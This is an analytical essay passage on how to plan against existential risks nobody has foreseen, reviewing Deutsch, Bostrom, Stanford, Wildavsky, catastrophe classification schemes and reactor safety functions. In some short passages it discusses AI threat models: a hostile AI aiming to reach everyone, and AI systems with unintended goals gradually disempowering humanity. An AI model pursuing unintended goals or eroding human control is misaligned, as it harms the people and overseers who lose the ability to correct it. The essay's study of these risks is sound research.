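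In chapter 9 of *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch developed this into the principle of optimism, that all evils are due to insufficient knowledge. He distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which is a claim to know what nobody can know yet. He points out that people in 1900 had no conception of nuclear power, let alone a view that it was unlikely. He takes the precautionary principle to mean avoiding everything not known to be safe, and calls it blind pessimism. A society that stopped creating knowledge to avoid new dangers would have no defence against those already on their way.

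Deutsch's main example in the talk is a poor one. He said that by the time people knew about global warming it was probably too late to avoid a disaster, and he wrongly claimed that the best available science in the 1970s predicted an ice age caused by industrial emissions. Thomas Peterson, William Connolley and John Fleck surveyed papers from 1965 to 1979 for *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (2008) and found 44 that pointed towards warming and 7 that pointed towards cooling. Scientists foresaw the problem, but governments were slow to act on what they knew. That kind of failure is at least as much a reason for better prevention as for better cures.

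A larger difficulty is that a soluble problem can still kill everyone before anyone solves it. Deutsch accepts this, and says that survival depends on whether we create the relevant knowledge in time. The time available varies enormously between dangers. Repair is possible only if people can find and apply a solution between the first recognisable sign of trouble and the point of no return. Opponents of a regime that is gradually making itself permanent might have years. Bostrom describes a speculative disaster at the other extreme, in which a particle accelerator tips empty space into a lower-energy state. The change would spread at the speed of light and tear all matter apart. No signal could outrun it, so people would have no warning and no chance to fix the problem once it had started.

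Deutsch would also reject the way this question measures risk. He responded to the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate that civilisation has only a 50% chance of surviving this century by saying that probability is not the right category for the subject. In the later book he contrasts the future of civilisation with Russian roulette. A player knows how many chambers the gun has, but the future depends on ideas that nobody has had yet. A commenter on *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, a forum post about a talk he gave in 2011, answers that probability is "simply what happens when you reason from incomplete information". On that understanding, which Kaplan and Garrick share, probability applies to what people will do as well as to guns.

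The commenter seems to be right about what probability is, but Deutsch has a point that such numbers can have little basis. Still, anyone dividing a budget between telescopes and general research is guessing how much of the danger lies outside the list, whether or not they write down a number. If Deutsch won't assign even a rough probability, he can't say whether general research should get a tenth of the budget or nine-tenths.

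### Bostrom's catch-all and Stanford's induction

Bostrom assigned rough probabilities to existential risks, including unforeseen ones. He divided the risks into four classes. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions, "crunches" are permanent failures to develop further, "shrieks" are futures that achieve only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable, and "whimpers" are slow declines in which the things we value gradually disappear. Each class has a catch-all category, "something unforeseen", because he thought it would be foolish to be confident that people have already imagined every significant risk, and future science may well reveal new ways of destroying the world.

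Bostrom ranked eleven "bangs", or sudden disasters, roughly by how likely he thought they were to cause extinction. He put "something unforeseen" seventh, below nuclear war and engineered disease but above asteroid impact and naturally occurring disease. He meant the order only as a basis for discussion, but it shows that someone can take unforeseen dangers seriously without thinking that they make up most of the risk.

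The catch-all is also narrower than it sounds. Bostrom excludes any hazard he had considered and dismissed as too unlikely to end humanity, including supervolcanoes, solar flares and the loss of biodiversity. Supervolcanoes later appeared on the lists by Ord and RAND. So a danger can be missing from a list because its author judged it too unlikely. This is a different mistake from failing to imagine the danger, because better evidence might correct it but more imagination would not.

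Bostrom makes a more specific argument in his entry on physics disasters. The disasters people have described, such as the collapse of empty space or a small black hole that swallows the Earth, seem impossible according to the best current theories. He is more worried that an experiment might go wrong in a more realistic way that nobody has thought of, because physicists keep discovering strange phenomena. The strength of this argument depends on how closely future discoveries resemble past ones, and none of the past ones has caused a disaster of this kind during an experiment.

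The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues more carefully from a track record. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he claims that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of when the evidence supported equally well other theories that nobody had yet conceived. Later scientists accepted some of those alternatives. His main examples come from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin supposed that every part of the body throws off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both grow from the same inherited material, which the parent's body need not produce. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably also missing serious alternatives to their fundamental theories.

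This matters most when people reason by elimination, accepting one explanation because they have ruled out the others. The method fails if the true explanation was never among the candidates. People reason in the same way when they find a safeguard for each danger on a list and conclude that humanity is safe.

The main reply to Stanford is that today's scientists are better at thinking of alternatives than Darwin's generation was. The philosopher Michael Devitt argues that scientific methods and instruments have improved so much that past failures are a poor guide to how scientists perform now. Ludwig Fahrbach, answering an older argument from the history of rejected theories, adds that about 80% of scientific work has been done since 1950 and that the most successful theories have been stable over that time. Stanford responds that professional careers, peer review and competition for grants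 have made scientists more cautious, so they may now explore a narrower range of ideas than the independent gentlemen scientists of the nineteenth century did.

The reply may work for chemistry, but it is less convincing for existential risk, which few people have studied for long. Bostrom complained in 2002 that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risk. Stable theories also give only limited protection against new dangers, because people can create dangers by combining things they already understand. Scientists discovered nuclear winter, for example, without revising any fundamental law of physics.

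However, Stanford's evidence concerns theories that scientists failed to conceive of, and most theories are harmless. General relativity, for example, replaced Newton's account of gravity without giving anyone a practical way to end the world. We can't infer a large q from Stanford's induction without knowing how often ideas that people had failed to conceive of turned out to be ways of causing irrecoverable harm, and his cases from biology don't provide that frequency.

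Even a small risk from each discovery could add up over a long future. In a later paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If each discovery independently had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being fatal, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 discoveries and less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000.

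*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that independent draws are an unrealistic model of technological progress because they don't allow one technology to reduce the danger from later ones. If what people learned from every hundred discoveries halved the danger from each of the next hundred, the chance of surviving them all would level off at about 82% instead of falling toward zero. Deutsch's optimism requires something like this decline in danger, but nobody has shown that either this model or independent draws describes the real world.

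### Resilience and broad interventions

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky based a policy on the idea that people cannot foresee most dangers. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he distinguished anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, from resilience, which means coping with unexpected dangers once they appear and learning to recover. Anticipation puts resources into defences against particular dangers, and those resources may be wasted if something else happens. A resilient society keeps more of its wealth, skill and knowledge in forms it can use against whatever danger arises. Wildavsky still thought anticipation suitable where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it.

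He based his case on the need for trial and error. If people must know how something will turn out before they try it, he argued, they cannot do anything. They also lose the chance to reduce existing dangers, since a new drug or machine may be safer than the one it would replace. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), he and the anthropologist Mary Douglas described safety as something people achieve over time by learning from error, so a society that makes fewer mistakes has fewer to learn from. They also warned that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it to people who have no experience with it.

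Popper's own politics were similar. He recommended "piecemeal" reform, a series of small changes whose results people can check and reverse, because nobody can foresee all the effects of rebuilding a whole society at once. This approach depends on mistakes being small enough to reverse.

Beckstead's case for broad interventions concerns much longer periods. The people who meet a future challenge will usually know far more about it than we do, and they will do most of the work to address it. On this reasoning, we can help most by leaving them better informed, more capable, better motivated and more able to cooperate. Because such help does not depend on guessing correctly what they will face, it is less likely to be wasted than a safeguard against a specific danger, which may never arrive. However, Ord's comparison of funding suggests that the next dollar may still do more good if spent on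 targeted work.

But making people more capable also makes them more dangerous. Faster economic growth would bring better vaccines sooner, and probably better methods of making pathogens. Bostrom treats developments that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, with some exceptions. He recommends "differential technological development", or speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. In biology, he would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delay the development of biological weapons. This is more selective than general growth, but it requires some idea of which technologies are dangerous, so it can't fully protect against unforeseen dangers.

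Some forms of general capacity could cause irrecoverable harm. Bostrom lists superintelligence and surveillance among the technologies that would reduce a broad range of threats, but he also lists both as dangers. Advanced surveillance, for instance, might enable a misguided world government to protect itself from every revolt. He acknowledges that dictators could misuse surveillance, and suggests arrangements that let citizens watch the agencies that watch them. Still, a government that builds general capacity because it can't identify the dangers in advance might create one of those on Bostrom's list.

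One of his proposals, a public watchdog with authority to commission reviews of potentially hazardous physics experiments before they take place, falls between a targeted safeguard and general capacity. The reviewers would need to know only which activities deserve a closer look, and they could search each one for new dangers without a list of everything that could go wrong. This seems a sensible response to Popper, because the search would happen close to when new knowledge appears. It would miss dangers from activities nobody thought worth reviewing.

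### The objection that learning requires survival

People who prefer resilience usually point to a record of learning successfully from failures, as in aviation. Bostrom objects that nobody can learn from an irrecoverable disaster. His objection is more damaging to the view that the dangers cannot be listed than to the view that they can. Astronomers and engineers can develop a safeguard against asteroids before any large impact, but if general resilience improves only after failures, it cannot improve in response to an irrecoverable one.

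Popper's philosophy contains a general answer. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), he wrote that scientists try to let their false theories die in their place, whereas an animal that acts on a false belief may die with it. People can use trial and error on paper, in a laboratory or in a computer model. So the objection holds only if they can't learn enough in these safer ways or from smaller disasters.

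Smaller disasters can help us understand or prepare for some larger ones. Bostrom notes that impacts by small meteors help to establish the probability of large ones. Astronomers can make this inference because the same physics governs both and small impacts are much more common. The object that exploded over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908 was about 60 metres across and felled trees within 40 kilometres. An object would probably have to be at least a kilometre wide to cause human extinction, and more likely between 3 and 10. The monitoring, quarantine and stockpiles that contain an ordinary epidemic would also help against a much worse one. But Bostrom says there is no precedent for most of the serious existential risks.

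Near misses are also hard to interpret. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), a paper about how organisations learn from rare events, James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz point out that when two aircraft nearly collide, an airline can conclude that its system is dangerous because they came so close, or safe because the pilots avoided the collision. The management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found in experiments published in 2008 that people who knew about an earlier near miss were more willing to take the same risk. A near miss therefore improves safety only if the people in charge treat it as a partial failure. Many will be tempted to treat it as a success, especially when caution is expensive.

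Theory can sometimes be used to assess a danger without first experiencing the disaster. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations persuaded them that it would not. A similar argument supports the safety of particle accelerators. Cosmic rays collide in nature at far higher energy densities than physicists could produce when Bostrom was writing, with no sign of catastrophe. Bostrom finds this reassuring but incomplete, because something other than energy density might matter, and future experiments might combine conditions in new ways.

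Calculations can also be wrong. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out that the probability of a disaster is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound argument) × P(sound argument) + P(disaster | flawed argument) × P(flawed argument).

Suppose a safety calculation puts the risk at one in a billion, but one such calculation in a thousand has a serious flaw, and the risk in those cases is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the real risk about a thousand times the calculated figure. Refining the calculation would hardly change this unless it also made a flaw less likely. A more important limit here is that a physicist can calculate whether the atmosphere would ignite only after somebody has thought of the possibility. Calculation can rule out or rank the dangers already on a list, but it is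 much less useful for finding those that are missing.

The remaining reply, and the one that best suits Deutsch, is that the knowledge can come from other fields. In his talk he describes a quasar, a distant object in which matter falls towards a huge black hole and some of it shoots out in jets at nearly the speed of light. Nobody could survive near such a jet for an instant, yet astronomers can explain how it works. So people can understand lethal things without being exposed to them. General capacity can also grow without such exposure, since a laboratory that studies ordinary diseases trains the people and develops the methods that would be needed against an extraordinary one.

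But Deutsch says that creating knowledge requires evidence as well as matter and energy. Light from quasars reaches Earth whether or not anyone looks for it, but evidence about a future technology may not exist until somebody builds at least part of it. The reply is therefore stronger for natural dangers, where we can observe examples from a safe distance, than for the human-made ones that most worry Bostrom and Ord.

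The evidence occasionally turns up by accident. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice created a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. Scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. Work on pest control had revealed a possible danger to people before anyone had suffered from it, which is the kind of learning the second view depends on. The researchers quickly published their results in the open scientific literature, where anyone planning a biological attack could read them.

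These replies only partly answer the objection. People can build general capacity without surviving an existential catastrophe, but they have few ways to find out how well it would work against one. How hospitals cope with influenza is some evidence of how they would cope with a worse respiratory disease, but almost none of how they would cope with a danger that works differently. So g, the fraction of all risk that general capacity removes, is most uncertain for the unfamiliar dangers that are supposed to justify the spending.

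## The view that causes are many but routes to irrecoverable loss are few

Supporters of the third view focus on how a catastrophe could become irrecoverable rather than on what might cause it. Whatever its cause, an irrecoverable catastrophe has to kill everyone, prevent the survivors from ever rebuilding, or permanently deprive people of control over their future. If few routes lead to those outcomes, people could block those routes without knowing what will start the next disaster. Planners could then build something more definite than general capacity, and it would still work against some dangers nobody has named.

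In the earlier example, the list of causes had 80% coverage, and unnamed dangers made up 2 of the 10 percentage points of risk. Suppose that all the named dangers, and unnamed dangers worth 1.5 of those 2 points, could become irrecoverable only by routes that researchers have already identified. A list of those routes would have 95% coverage, even with no causes added to the original list. The 1.5 is invented and the real figure is unknown, but the third view depends on the real figure being high.

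### Systems, spread and failures of prevention

Avin, Wintle and colleagues, in *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), break every global catastrophe into a critical system, a mechanism of global spread, and a failure to prevent or limit the damage. A critical system is anything whose disruption beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. If a large asteroid hits Earth, for example, the critical system is food production, the mechanism of spread is dust that travels around the world, and the failure is that nobody could deflect the asteroid.

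Avin and colleagues sort the critical systems into seven groups: physical, biogeochemical, cellular, anatomical, whole-organism, ecological and sociotechnological. People need working cells and organs to stay alive. Higher-level systems such as food supply and health care keep the population at its present size and make it more resilient.

The mechanisms of spread fall into three groups: natural processes that act worldwide, such as winds that carry dust; human networks, such as air travel and the internet; and replicators, such as bacteria, computer worms and ideologies, which make copies of themselves. Without at least one of these mechanisms, a crop failure in one region does not threaten humanity. A modern pandemic has at least two, because the pathogen copies itself and travels through airports.

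Prevention can fail because of individuals, relations between people, institutions, or problems beyond any single institution, such as political conflicts that stop governments from cooperating. Separating these failures is useful because they need different remedies. A pandemic that began because governments failed to monitor animal diseases might do the same damage as one that began with a laboratory leak, but better monitoring of animals would not have stopped the leak.

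*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) counts 45 critical systems in this scheme. Even with only three groups of mechanisms and four levels of failure, there are 45 × 3 × 4 = 540 combinations, which is too many to call few. Planners would not need 540 safeguards, however, because strengthening one system helps in every combination that includes it. Many of the 45 systems may also matter little for irrecoverable loss, since Avin and colleagues are concerned with disasters that kill a large part of humanity, and people could recover from most of those.

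Avin and colleagues also hope that researchers will discover unknown unknowns by exploring combinations that nobody has studied. This seems a better way to search than inventing new disasters from scratch. But they concede that even an exhaustive search of the scheme would not rule out "black swans", or extreme surprises, and that researchers may never have a complete list of catastrophic risks.

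### Origin, scaling and endgame

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose a shorter scheme that covers only extinction. They divide an extinction into three phases, each with its own defence. Prevention could stop the damage from starting (origin), response could stop it from becoming global (scaling), and resilience could stop the catastrophe from wiping out the species (endgame).

They classify origins by how many people cause the harm and whether those people foresee or intend it. Nobody causes a natural risk, such as an asteroid impact. A small group creates an "unseen" risk if it is unaware of the danger, an "accident" risk if it knows of the danger but means no harm, and a "malicious" risk if it intends harm. When a large population causes the damage, the corresponding classes are "latent", "commons" and "conflict" risks. Asbestos was a latent danger on a smaller scale, because people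 used it widely before learning that it damaged their health. In a commons risk, people know about the damage but fail to coordinate to stop it.

The scheme therefore has two places for unforeseen dangers. Both are more useful than Bostrom's "something unforeseen" because each describes a situation in which people can take precautions. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend regular searches for new hazards, careful risk management at institutions whose work might be dangerous, and organisations in which warnings reach decision-makers.

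Risks can reach global scale in three ways. A "large" risk, such as an asteroid impact, is already global when people first have a chance to respond to the damage. A "leverage" risk grows enormously in one step or a few, as when a handful of commanders start a nuclear war. A "cascading" risk, such as an epidemic, grows through many moderate steps, so people usually have more chances to interrupt it.

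The endgame classes come closest to a list of routes to irrecoverable loss. The table gives an example of each class and a defence that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest or that follows from their account.

| Endgame | How it ends humanity | Example | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubiquity | It reaches everywhere people could live | A burst of gamma rays from space | Settlements on other planets |
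| Vector | People carry it wherever they go | An engineered pandemic | Isolated, self-sufficient communities |
| Agency | Someone deliberately tries to reach everyone | A hostile AI | Refuges that still work after society breaks down |
| Habitat | The environment can no longer support people | Years without harvests after an asteroid impact | Shelters and secure food production |
| Capability | Society permanently loses an ability it needs | A collapse from which civilisation never recovers | Preparation for rebuilding |

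This list is nearly complete by construction. A catastrophe that kills everyone directly must be everywhere, travel with people, be deliberately aimed at everyone, or reach everyone by chance, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set aside as too unlikely. A catastrophe that leaves survivors can still end the species by damaging either their surroundings or the people and society that remain. But the list is nearly complete partly because it is vague. "Society permanently loses an ability it needs" could describe almost anything, and is little more useful to a planner than Kaplan and Garrick's "other". Habitat risk is more useful, because people know what they need from their environment.

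Different causes can lead to irrecoverable loss by the same route. An asteroid impact and a nuclear war triggered by a false alarm begin very differently, but either might make it impossible to grow enough food. One cause can also lead to irrecoverable loss by several routes. Survivors of a nuclear war might have enough to eat but never rebuild, and then die in a later disaster that an advanced civilisation could easily have avoided. Blocking one route therefore helps against many causes, but it may not fully deal with any of them.

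Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability that a given risk causes extinction as

p = c × g × e,

where c is the probability that it causes a catastrophe at all, g is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe then causes extinction. If these are 10%, 20% and 5%, p is 0.1%. Halving any one of them halves p, so the best place to spend money is wherever people can most cheaply halve a probability. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1 and very hard to reduce, which leaves deflection and food security as the better investments. With a large enough budget, diminishing returns usually make it best to spend substantial amounts on all three defences.

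The formula also shows why routes matter for dangers nobody has listed. A safeguard that halves e along one route halves the risk from every cause that acts through that route, provided it works equally well against all of them. That condition may fail for the dangers people know least about.

One event can also weaken several defences at once, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention but leave out of their calculation. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on the runway of an airport that had received traffic diverted by a terrorist attack at another airport. The airport was so congested that controllers could not keep taxiing planes off the runway. Similarly, the worst harm from a global catastrophe might be that it leaves people unprepared for the next one.

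### One food plan for three disasters

Blocked sunlight is the clearest example of a shared route. An asteroid impact throws up dust, a super-eruption produces a haze of sulphur compounds, and cities burning after a nuclear war send up soot. In each case the particles spread around the world, less sunlight reaches the ground, harvests fail for several years, and people may starve far from the original disaster. Avin and colleagues suggest considering all three together and developing ways to produce food after any of them. They cite *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2015), in which David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce propose foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms that grow on dead wood and edible bacteria that live on natural gas.

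Safeguards aimed at the causes overlap much less. Asteroid deflection and nuclear disarmament each address only one cause, and neither would prevent a volcanic eruption. Since Willis and colleagues found no credible way to prevent a super-eruption, a food plan may be among the best defences against one.

The plan could also help against a cause that nobody had thought of. People knew long before 1982 that a volcanic eruption could ruin harvests on other continents. A government that had developed such foods in the 1970s to prepare for an eruption would have been partly prepared for nuclear winter before anyone thought of it. This is the best argument for planning around routes.

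But the three disasters are alike only in that they block sunlight. A nuclear war would also destroy factories, ports and power stations, perhaps in the countries best able to produce unusual foods, and make governments less willing to share. A plan that would work after a volcanic eruption might therefore fail after a nuclear war. Avin and colleagues caution that being useful against several risks does not by itself make a measure a priority, because its cost and effectiveness and the probability of each disaster also matter.

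It is also unclear how much irrecoverable risk the plan would remove. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say a loss of harvests could cause extinction if it lasted long enough. But if such losses usually ended sooner, and the survivors would have rebuilt without the plan, a food plan could save billions of lives and still have little effect on existential risk.

### What reactor operators changed after Three Mile Island

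Nuclear engineers adopted similar reasoning after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Lochbaum (2016) explains in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* that before then, operators had to diagnose the cause of an accident to know which procedure to follow. Even the right procedure helped little if the equipment they needed was out of order.

Corcoran, Porter and colleagues (1981), in *The Critical Safety Functions and Plant Operation*, argued that the next serious threat would differ from Three Mile Island, so it would be unwise to concentrate on that sequence. Engineers predict the results of an accident from its initial cause, the plant's design and condition, and the operators' actions. If they are wrong about any of these, the prediction is less reliable. Corcoran and colleagues proposed that operators monitor ten "safety functions", groups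 of actions that prevent the core from melting or limit the release of radiation. Operators could then protect the plant even if they couldn't identify what had gone wrong. Plants have at least two possible ways to carry out these functions, so operators may have an alternative when one system fails.

Seabrook Training Center's *Emergency Response Procedures* (1984), training material for operators at a plant in New Hampshire, lists six critical safety functions in order of priority:

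1. Subcriticality: the nuclear chain reaction stays shut down.
2. Core cooling: coolant carries heat away from the fuel.
3. Heat sink: the coolant has somewhere to release that heat.
4. Integrity: the vessel and pipes that hold the coolant stay intact.
5. Containment: the building around the reactor keeps radioactive material inside.
6. Inventory: the reactor has the right amount of coolant.

The list can be short because the reactor has only a few physical barriers against a release: the fuel and its metal cladding, the cooling system, and the containment building. Each function protects at least one of them. Operators check the functions with flow charts whose outcomes range from green (satisfied) to red (in jeopardy). On the core cooling chart, a core exit temperature of 1,200°F (about 650°C) leads directly to red and to a procedure for immediate action. Operators follow the same chart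 whether a pipe has broken, a pump has failed or somebody has sabotaged the plant.

Seabrook Training Center gives two advantages of this method. It does not depend on which event started the accident, and it provides guidance for accidents more severe than the plant's designers had assumed. But it is generally not enough to bring a plant to full recovery, so operators kept procedures for specific accidents and could return to them once the threatened function was safe. EDF Energy, a British electricity company, also describes emergency procedures based on the state of the plant, although they cover only conditions already considered in its safety case. Engineers thus added a list of functions to their list of accidents and continued to use both.

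There is little direct evidence that the change made reactors safer. NRC's *Task I.C*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's account of its work on procedures after the accident, estimates the effect of better procedures of all kinds. In pressurised-water reactors, the most common type, they would reduce the frequency of core melts by 28%, from one per 12,800 years of reactor operation to one per 17,900. The NRC assumed that emergency procedures would account for about three-quarters of the benefit.

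However, the analysts had assumed that better procedures would reduce human error by 30%, so their result can't be evidence that the procedures worked. They also didn't separate the effect of monitoring safety functions from that of clearer instructions. Operating experience could not easily settle the question either, because with 100 reactors the two rates imply one core melt every 128 years and one every 179 years, and it would take centuries to tell them apart. Simulator trials of accidents that the crews had never practised would be a quicker test.

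### Whether the list of routes is complete

Engineers know a reactor's barriers because they built them. Nobody designed civilisation, so a list of the things it must not lose depends much more on the judgement of whoever writes it. Even for reactors, Corcoran and colleagues list ten functions and Seabrook Training Center lists six, partly because the longer list includes systems that keep the other functions working.

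Lists of routes for AI vary more. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reviews earlier overviews and finds their coverage and categories "fairly subjective". Some list two kinds of risk, others three, four or six. They also mix causes with routes. For example, "malicious use" is a way for a disaster to start, whereas "overreliance" is closer to a way for it to become irrecoverable. The same risks can be divided in many ways, so these differences don't prove that anything is missing. But Chin chose six risks to analyze because researchers commonly discuss them, so the analysis can't reveal a route that nobody discusses.

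The two general schemes have a more obvious gap, since they don't cover cases in which people are numerous, healthy and rich but have permanently lost control of their future. Avin and colleagues deal with disasters that kill a large part of humanity, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explicitly leave out existential catastrophes other than extinction.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) is a conceptual analysis that does not estimate how likely any outcome is. It covers three forms of irrecoverable loss that AI could cause: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and permanent disempowerment. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way to regain it. The initiating causes the paper considers include AI systems that pursue unintended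 goals, people who use AI to do harm, failures within organisations, and competition that leads developers to deploy systems unsafely.

One route passes through a catastrophe. AI causes harm in the real world, the harm spreads, people fail to stop it, and it becomes a disaster from which civilisation does not recover. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step requires its own evidence. For instance, showing that AI could wreck the world economy does not show that it could kill people in remote places who depend very little on that economy.

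The other route is gradual and need not involve a disaster. Institutions hand important decisions to automated systems because the systems seem more capable or reliable. Each handover may be reasonable, but together they can weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions and change course. If people also lose every realistic means of restoring those institutions, the loss is permanent.

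Sienicki and Sienicki divide the total probability accordingly:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without catastrophe),

where Q is the probability of avoiding every existential outcome after a catastrophe. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 10%, Q is 80%, and gradual disempowerment contributes another percentage point. The total is then 3%. Raising Q to 100% with perfect plans for survival and recovery would remove 2 of the 3 points but leave the last one untouched.

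The schemes built around physical disasters do not cover this last point well, because food, electricity and health care might work better than ever while people lost control. Capability risk comes closest among the classes used by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, since one of their examples is a society that can no longer adapt to new circumstances. But they include this example only because such a society might eventually die out, so a comfortable society that lasted for millions of years under rules nobody could change would not qualify.

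The same gap includes value lock-in, in which civilisation is permanently governed by one set of values. For example, a world government might build machines to enforce its founders' morality forever. Every part of that society could work as the founders intended. If the great powers of 1700 had been able to do this, slavery might still be legal in much of the world.

Supporters of the third view can reply by adding one more function to protect, people's ability to challenge and reverse decisions about how society works. The list would still be short, but this entry is hard to make specific enough to act on. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a number between 0 and 1, but acknowledge that the scale is uncalibrated and does not specify how influence is divided among people. A reactor operator can act on a reading of 1,200°F, but nobody knows what reading would show that people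 had handed over too much agency. Some safeguards, such as keeping the authority to overrule automated systems and the means to replace them, don't need a threshold and would at least preserve the chance to correct a mistake.

Sienicki and Sienicki call their two routes illustrative, not exhaustive. They also give a reason to doubt that one safeguard near the start of a route could block every cause. Limiting AI systems' autonomy would make it harder for a system to do harm by itself, but a system with little autonomy could still help a person who wanted to do harm. Plans for survival and recovery cover more causes because they apply later, when many different disasters may look alike, but relying on them means accepting that a great many people may die first.

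### Whether an adversary can find another route

Blocking most routes to irrecoverable loss can protect less against an intelligent enemy than against natural disasters, because an enemy can switch routes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that someone who wanted to leave no survivors could anticipate people's survival plans and respond to them. Suppose natural disasters contribute 1 percentage point of risk through each of five routes. Blocking four of them cuts the total from 5 points to 1. But if an enemy can choose any of the five and has a 10% chance of success with each, blocking four leaves the chance at 10%, because the enemy takes the fifth.

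Real attackers have less freedom than this. Some routes are much harder than others, so blocking the easy ones would still stop many attackers. A new weapon would also not necessarily create a new route, because the attacker would still have to reach submarine crews and isolated peoples, or prevent them from ever rebuilding.

Secrecy also matters more when the danger is deliberate. Hiding a refuge doesn't protect it from an asteroid, but an enemy has to find the refuge before attacking it. A published list of the systems civilisation can't survive without could help governments protect those systems, but it could also help an attacker choose targets.

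Defending the final stage against an enemy may therefore be less effective than preventing the attack. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that restricting access to dangerous information might stop many malicious groups, whichever critical system they meant to attack. Restricting access would be much less effective against an AI system that could discover the information itself.

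## How the list of known dangers has changed since 1930

In *The Precipice*, Ord imagines asking the scientists of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. He thinks they would have missed most of the dangers in his book, especially the human-made ones. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* quotes this passage and Ord's supporting dates. Physicists discovered fission only in 1938, scientists did not seriously discuss artificial intelligence until the 1950s, and biologists first demonstrated genetic engineering in the 1960s. Global warming is a partial exception, since the idea goes back to 1896, but it gained support only in the 1960s and wide recognition as a risk in the 1980s. By Ord's estimates, engineered pandemics and AI carry most of the risk from the dangers he names, so a list made in 1930 would have covered very little of that risk.

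Some writers had come closer than the scientists to anticipating these dangers. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), a plague nearly wipes out humanity. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), manufactured workers exterminate their makers. In his essay *Shall We All Commit Suicide?* (1924), Winston Churchill asked whether a bomb the size of an orange might one day destroy a whole block of buildings. But nobody in 1930 could have designed safeguards from these works, or distinguished their ideas from the many other imagined ends of the world that came to nothing.

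A weakness of the thought experiment is that it measures the answers of 1930 against today's beliefs. If some of today's fears are exaggerated, the scientists of 1930 would have missed less than Ord supposes. So it matters how well the first judgement of each danger held up, as well as when people made it.

The table gives rough dates for eight dangers and one false alarm. "Possible" means people could have caused the harm, whether or not they knew it.

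| Danger | Possible | Recognised | How | Judgement now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming | Since industrialisation | 1896 as an effect, 1980s as a major danger | Theory, then measurement | Serious, but existential only in extreme cases |
| Nuclear war | 1945, with arsenals large enough for a global disaster by the 1950s | 1945 | Theory, then use in war | On nearly every list |
| Nuclear winter | 1950s | 1982–83 | Theory, during a study of ozone | Plausible, with disputed severity |
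| Ozone loss from CFCs | 1930s | 1974, with the Antarctic hole reported in 1985 | Theory, then measurement | Under control and slowly reversing |
| Engineered pathogens | 1970s, for simple alterations | 1974–75 | Theory, then laboratory accidents | Among the gravest |
| Advanced AI | Disputed | 1951 | Theory | Among the gravest, with wide disagreement about probability |
| Self-replicating nanotechnology | Not yet | 1986 | Theory | No entry of its own on Ord's or RAND's list |
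| Mirror bacteria | Not yet, perhaps in 10 to 30 years | 1992 in passing, 2024 in depth | Theory | Possibly catastrophic, on thin evidence |
| Ignition of the atmosphere | Never | 1942 | Theory | Physically impossible |

People tended to notice a danger early when it lay in what someone was trying to build. Anyone who hoped to make a thinking machine or a self-copying robot had some reason to ask what it would do. The dangers people noticed late were side effects, and understanding them took a different science from the one that produced the technology.

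*We May be Systematically Underestimating the Probability of Annihilation* (Torres 2015) gives the car as an example. Horse manure was overwhelming large cities at the end of the nineteenth century, and an international planning conference on the problem broke up after three of its ten scheduled days. Many people then welcomed the car as an environmental saviour. Torres says that its effect on the climate was unknowable in practice at the time because climatology lacked the necessary theories. This is an overstatement, since the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had calculated in 1896 how much extra carbon dioxide would warm the Earth. But he expected the warming to be slow and rather pleasant, and hardly anyone connected it with cars or thought of it as a danger.

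### Nuclear winter

Early fears that nuclear war might end humanity were mainly about radiation. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of existential risk* records that Szilard warned in 1950 of a hydrogen bomb rigged to produce enough fallout to kill everyone on Earth. In a 1955 manifesto, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that spreading radioactive particles might end the human race. In 1975 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences examined the worldwide effects of a large nuclear war. It compared the dust from the explosions with that from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa and expected little change in the climate. The committee worried mainly about the ozone layer and gave little thought to smoke.

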